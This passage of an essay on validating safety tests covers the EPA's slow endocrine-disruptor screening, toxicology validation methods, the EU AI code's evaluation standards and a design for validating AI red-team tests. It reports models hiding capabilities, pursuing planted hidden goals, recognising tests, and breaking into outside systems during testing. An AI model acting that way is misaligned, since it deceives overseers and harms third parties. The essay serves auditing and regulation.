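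An advisory committee drawn from industry, government, health and environmental groups, and academia proposed a much bigger programme than Congress had required. It wanted the EPA to look at wildlife as well as people, at androgen and thyroid hormones as well as oestrogen, and at other chemicals besides pesticides. The EPA agreed in August 1998, and its list eventually grew to about 10,000 chemicals. Tier 1, a set of 11 tests, would show whether a chemical interacts with a hormone system, and Tier 2 would show whether it does harm and at what dose. But scientists had not yet validated most of the Tier 1 tests for this purpose, and doing so took most of the next decade.

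EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Tier 1 Screening Order Issuing Announcement* (2009) finally scheduled orders for 67 chemicals, starting that October. The agency sent out 762 orders because each manufacturer of a chemical got its own, according to a presentation by two of its officials, *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* (Cowles and Dix, 2015). Companies cancelled eight of the pesticides and took seven other ingredients off the pesticide market, which left 52 chemicals to test. Nobody knows whether the 15 withdrawn chemicals were more dangerous than the rest. Their makers may just have decided that sales didn't justify the cost of testing.

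In 2015 the EPA concluded that 18 of the 52 chemicals needed Tier 2 tests. But by early 2021 it had ordered Tier 2 human health tests for only two pesticides and no wildlife tests, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021). The EPA had published a second list of 109 chemicals more than two and a half years late and hadn't issued any test orders for them, although Congress had asked for 25 a year.

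The 52 chemicals were equivalent to about 4% of the 1,315 pesticides registered in 2020. At the pace of 2009 to 2021, screening 1,315 pesticides would take about 300 years. Even at 25 a year, it would take more than 50 years.

Progress since then has been slow. Shortly before settling a lawsuit over the programme in December 2024, the EPA demanded data on 24 high-priority pesticides, whose makers could also ask for a waiver or cite existing studies (EPA, 2025). EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* lists more than 200 lower-priority pesticides, and by 31 March 2026 the agency had demanded data on one of them. In August 2026 the programme's home page still had the heading "Rebuilding the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program".

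### How scientists validate a toxicity test

Two bodies set most of the rules for this kind of proof. ICCVAM is a committee of US federal agencies that Congress made permanent in 2000. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published guidance in 2005. Both ask whether a test is reliable and whether it is relevant to a stated purpose, which is close to asking whether it is valid.

The organisers first state what the test is for and write a protocol detailed enough for a stranger to follow. One laboratory repeats the test to see whether it gets the same result each time. Several laboratories then test the same samples, labelled with codes instead of names so that nobody can adjust a result to fit what they expect. The organisers compare the results with a reference, usually an older animal test or data from people, and independent scientists review the whole study.

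The OECD validated one of the EPA's Tier 1 tests, which detects chemicals that act like oestrogen. A laboratory gives the chemical to rats that make little oestrogen of their own, either because they are young or because they have no ovaries. If the chemical mimics the hormone, the uterus grows, and the laboratory measures the change by weighing it. In one phase of the validation, laboratories in several countries received coded samples of weak oestrogens, including bisphenol A, and of one chemical that should have had no effect. The OECD adopted the test as an international guideline in 2007.

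A validation study gives a regulator the accuracy figures that are missing for penetration tests and red teaming. In 2007, Horst Spielmann and colleagues reported a trial of skin irritation tests that use layers of human cells instead of rabbits. Laboratories tested 58 coded chemicals. The better of the two main tests caught 75% of the irritants and correctly cleared 81% of the other chemicals. A regulator can decide whether that is good enough, or ask for a second test to catch some of the irritants the first one missed.

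### Nobody validated the rabbits

In that trial, a chemical counted as an "irritant" if it irritated rabbits. Regulators had used the rabbit test since the 1940s, long before anyone required a validation study, and it would have had trouble passing one. In 1971 Carrol Weil and Robert Scala published a comparison of results from more than 20 laboratories that had tested the same substances on rabbits' eyes and skin. Some laboratories rated certain substances among the most irritating, while others rated them among the least. Dagmar Jírová and colleagues (2010) later ran patch tests on human volunteers and found that only five of 16 substances classified as irritants from rabbit data irritated people's skin.

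Even a validated animal test can be an unreliable benchmark. Nicole Kleinstreuer and colleagues (2016) collected published results from the rat uterus test. Of the 70 chemicals with at least two good-quality studies, about a quarter had conflicting results on whether they acted like oestrogen.

Judging new tests by how often they agree with the reference test puts better tests at a disadvantage. Suppose the reference gives the right answer for 80% of chemicals. A perfect new test will agree with it only 80% of the time. A new test that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the reference's, will agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. But a test that gives the same answers as the reference, including all its mistakes, will agree 100% of the time.

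Regulators still have a practical reason to judge new tests against animal results. They used those results to set many existing safety limits, and they can keep the limits if a new test agrees with the old one. But that agreement doesn't show that the limits protect people.

### What the requirement cost

The delay may have been expensive. The inspector general cites a 2016 study that estimated endocrine-disrupting pesticides cost the United States $42 billion a year. That figure depends heavily on expert judgements about how much disease these chemicals cause, and screening would have avoided only part of the cost. But if faster screening had avoided even 1%, it would have saved $420 million a year, 56 times the programme's 2021 budget.

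Validation caused only part of the delay. The EPA had its tests by 2009, but in the next 12 years the programme did little except screen the first 52 chemicals. One employee told the inspector general that previous leaders had instructed staff to act as if the programme had lost its funding, although Congress had paid for it. The EPA blames weak support from its leaders, repeated White House proposals to eliminate the budget, and a lack of fast, cheap methods. The 1998 decision to cover wildlife and more hormones also gave scientists more tests to validate.

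The EPA could also act without the programme. Between August 1999 and September 2009, it used its ordinary safety reviews to regulate 79 of 1,095 pesticides because of their effects on hormones. The programme had not identified any endocrine disruptors by 2011. The 1996 act also allowed "other scientifically relevant information" alongside validated tests. The agency's 2023 plan relies heavily on animal studies that companies had already submitted for other reasons, so it could probably have made some of these decisions much earlier.

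The validation work gave laboratories protocols they can follow. OECD countries accept each other's results from guideline tests, so a company doesn't have to repeat an experiment on more animals for each country. A regulator that bans a product based on a validated test also has a stronger case in court.

But even with validated tests, officials could change how they read the results. In 2015 EPA scientists, following criteria published in advance, recommended further wildlife tests for 17 pesticides. Later leaders had staff reconsider those 17 using a different approach, and a draft concluded that none needed further wildlife tests. Nobody reconsidered the 35 chemicals that had needed no further tests, and the inspector general warned that this could look biased. A fair review would have applied the new approach to all 52, which might have added some pesticides to the list for further testing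 as well as removing others.

Faster methods also became available soon after the EPA started using the slow ones. In 2015 the agency proposed replacing some Tier 1 tests with automated cell tests and a computer model. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Chemical Screening and Testing Progress* reports partial results from such methods for more than 1,800 chemicals. A law that requires tests to be validated first can therefore result in tests that are already out of date, and this danger is much greater for AI.

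### The EU code's rules for evaluations

The EU has taken a middle course. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced models now, and the voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets standards for the quality of those evaluations. Eight months earlier, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), fellows at the research organisation RAND, had noted that no such standards existed. They proposed internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability, and the code requires all of these except portability.

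| The code's term | What it means | How a company might show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal validity | Results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" | Large enough samples, repeated runs, keeping test questions out of the training data |
| External validity | Results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment" | Documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use, and how varied it is |
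| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | Review or repetition by outsiders, or giving the materials securely to the EU's AI Office |

This is much more demanding than the Chinese standard's question bank or New York's median rule. The code also expects testers to work as hard as a relevant attacker would to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, and to reduce the risk that a model hides what it can do. It suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

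The part on external validity is the weakest, because a company can describe how its test differs from real use without finding out whether the differences matter. OpenAI's comparison of predicted and actual misbehaviour would be much better evidence, but the code's examples include nothing like it. Reproducibility is also narrower here than in toxicology. If a second team runs the same software on the same questions and gets the same score, that shows the first team made no clerical error, but not that another competent team writing its own questions would reach the same conclusion about the model.

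On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes or fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that private "technical compliance dialogues" remain its first choice.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with the most advanced models got additional questions about Article 55, and that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wants to know how much access companies give to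 outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises press reports. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The models were being tested at the time, which points to a difficulty with external validity. A more realistic test environment gives better evidence, but models can also do more damage in it if it isn't properly sealed off.

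There appears to be no published decision on whether any company's evaluations meet the code's standard. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The code has 21 full signatories, though only some make models advanced enough for Article 55 to apply. A team of that size can read evaluation reports closely, but it will struggle to repeat many of the evaluations.

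### What 445 benchmarks measure

The code also relies on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. To count as "similarly safe" and skip outside evaluation, a new model must score no higher than an already assessed one on relevant benchmarks of dangerous abilities, and the company must have no other reason to expect a materially greater risk. If those benchmarks measure the wrong thing, a more dangerous model could still avoid outside scrutiny.

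The largest study of whether benchmarks measure the right thing is *Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences for evidence of construct validity. Most of the papers defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but experts disagree about nearly half of those definitions. Researchers use "reasoning" and "harmlessness", for instance, to mean different things.

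About a quarter of the benchmarks used tasks that happened to be easy to get, which can cause unexpected problems. For example, a mathematics exam for students without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it may not predict how the model handles harder numbers.

Only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models. Suppose one model gets 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions and another gets 83%. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. If a company used such a comparison to call its new model "similarly safe", that conclusion would depend partly on chance.

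Bean and colleagues judged what researchers had published about their benchmarks. A benchmark can work well even if its authors never explained why, and the review didn't cover AI companies' private tests for dangerous abilities. But a regulator can't assume that a test is valid just because a respected conference accepted the paper describing it.

### Designing a validation study for an AI test

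Suppose a regulator wants to know how well a red-team test detects models that deceive their users. Most of the steps from toxicology still apply, but two cause serious problems.

| Step | For a chemical test | For an AI test | Does it carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the protocol | Doses, animals or cells, and measurements | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, and how to judge answers | Yes |
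| Prepare coded samples | Chemicals with known effects | Models that researchers have trained to have a known fault, mixed with models without it | Mostly |
| Use several laboratories | Each tests the same samples | Each team tests the same models with the same access | Yes, if companies allow it |
| Compare with a reference | An older test or data from people | What models do after release | Only for fairly common harms |
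| Rely on the result later | The chemical stays the same | The next model may behave differently | No |

The organisers should also fix how they will interpret the results before any team starts, to avoid the EPA's mistake with the 17 pesticides.

Researchers have already tried coded samples on a small scale. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. A test of one model can't show how often auditors would catch such problems, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal. That should interest a regulator asking how much access outside evaluators get.

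A larger study could use 60 models, half of them with a planted fault. If a team finds 24 of the 30 faults, its catch rate is probably between 61% and 92%. This range is wide, but it is easily enough to distinguish a test that catches 90% of unsafe systems from one that catches 20%. If the team also raises false alarms about 3 of the 30 clean models, its false alarm rate is probably between 2% and 27%. Several teams should test the same 60 models, because the results may depend more on the team than on the method, as Anderson suspected of tiger teams.

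Planted faults, like the mock crimes in polygraph research, may not resemble the real thing. A fault that someone trained into a model may be easier to find than one that developed on its own. The organisers can plant faults in several ways and see whether the catch rate changes, but they can't include faults that nobody has thought of.

For fairly common harms, the regulator can use real conversations after release as the reference, as OpenAI did. There is no comparable data for rare catastrophes, but researchers can sometimes use an intermediate measure. In a human uplift study, they randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without a model's help and compare the two groups' results. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers advice on running such studies. They are slow and have to use harmless tasks in place of the dangerous ones, but they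 measure what people can do with a model rather than how the model answers test questions.

An uplift study could then serve as the reference for a cheaper benchmark. If researchers ran both on five models and got the same ranking, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because two unrelated rankings of five models match only one time in 120. The benchmark could still fail on a sixth model with very different abilities.

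Another serious problem is that validation can take longer than the gap between model releases. If a validation study takes a year and a company releases a new model every four months, the results will apply to a model three generations old. A newer model may be better at recognising tests, so a method that worked on the old one can stop working without anyone noticing. Validating every test from scratch for every model would repeat the EPA's experience on a much shorter timescale.

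A regulator could instead validate the method thoroughly once and then check it briefly on each new generation of models. Suppose the full study found a catch rate of 80%. For each new model, researchers plant ten faults in separate copies, and the regulator orders a new full study if the testers find six or fewer. This rule would trigger an unnecessary study about 12% of the time if the catch rate is still 80%, and would detect a drop to 40% about 95% of the time. Companies would have to give researchers copies of each model early enough to plant the faults before release, which no current law clearly requires.
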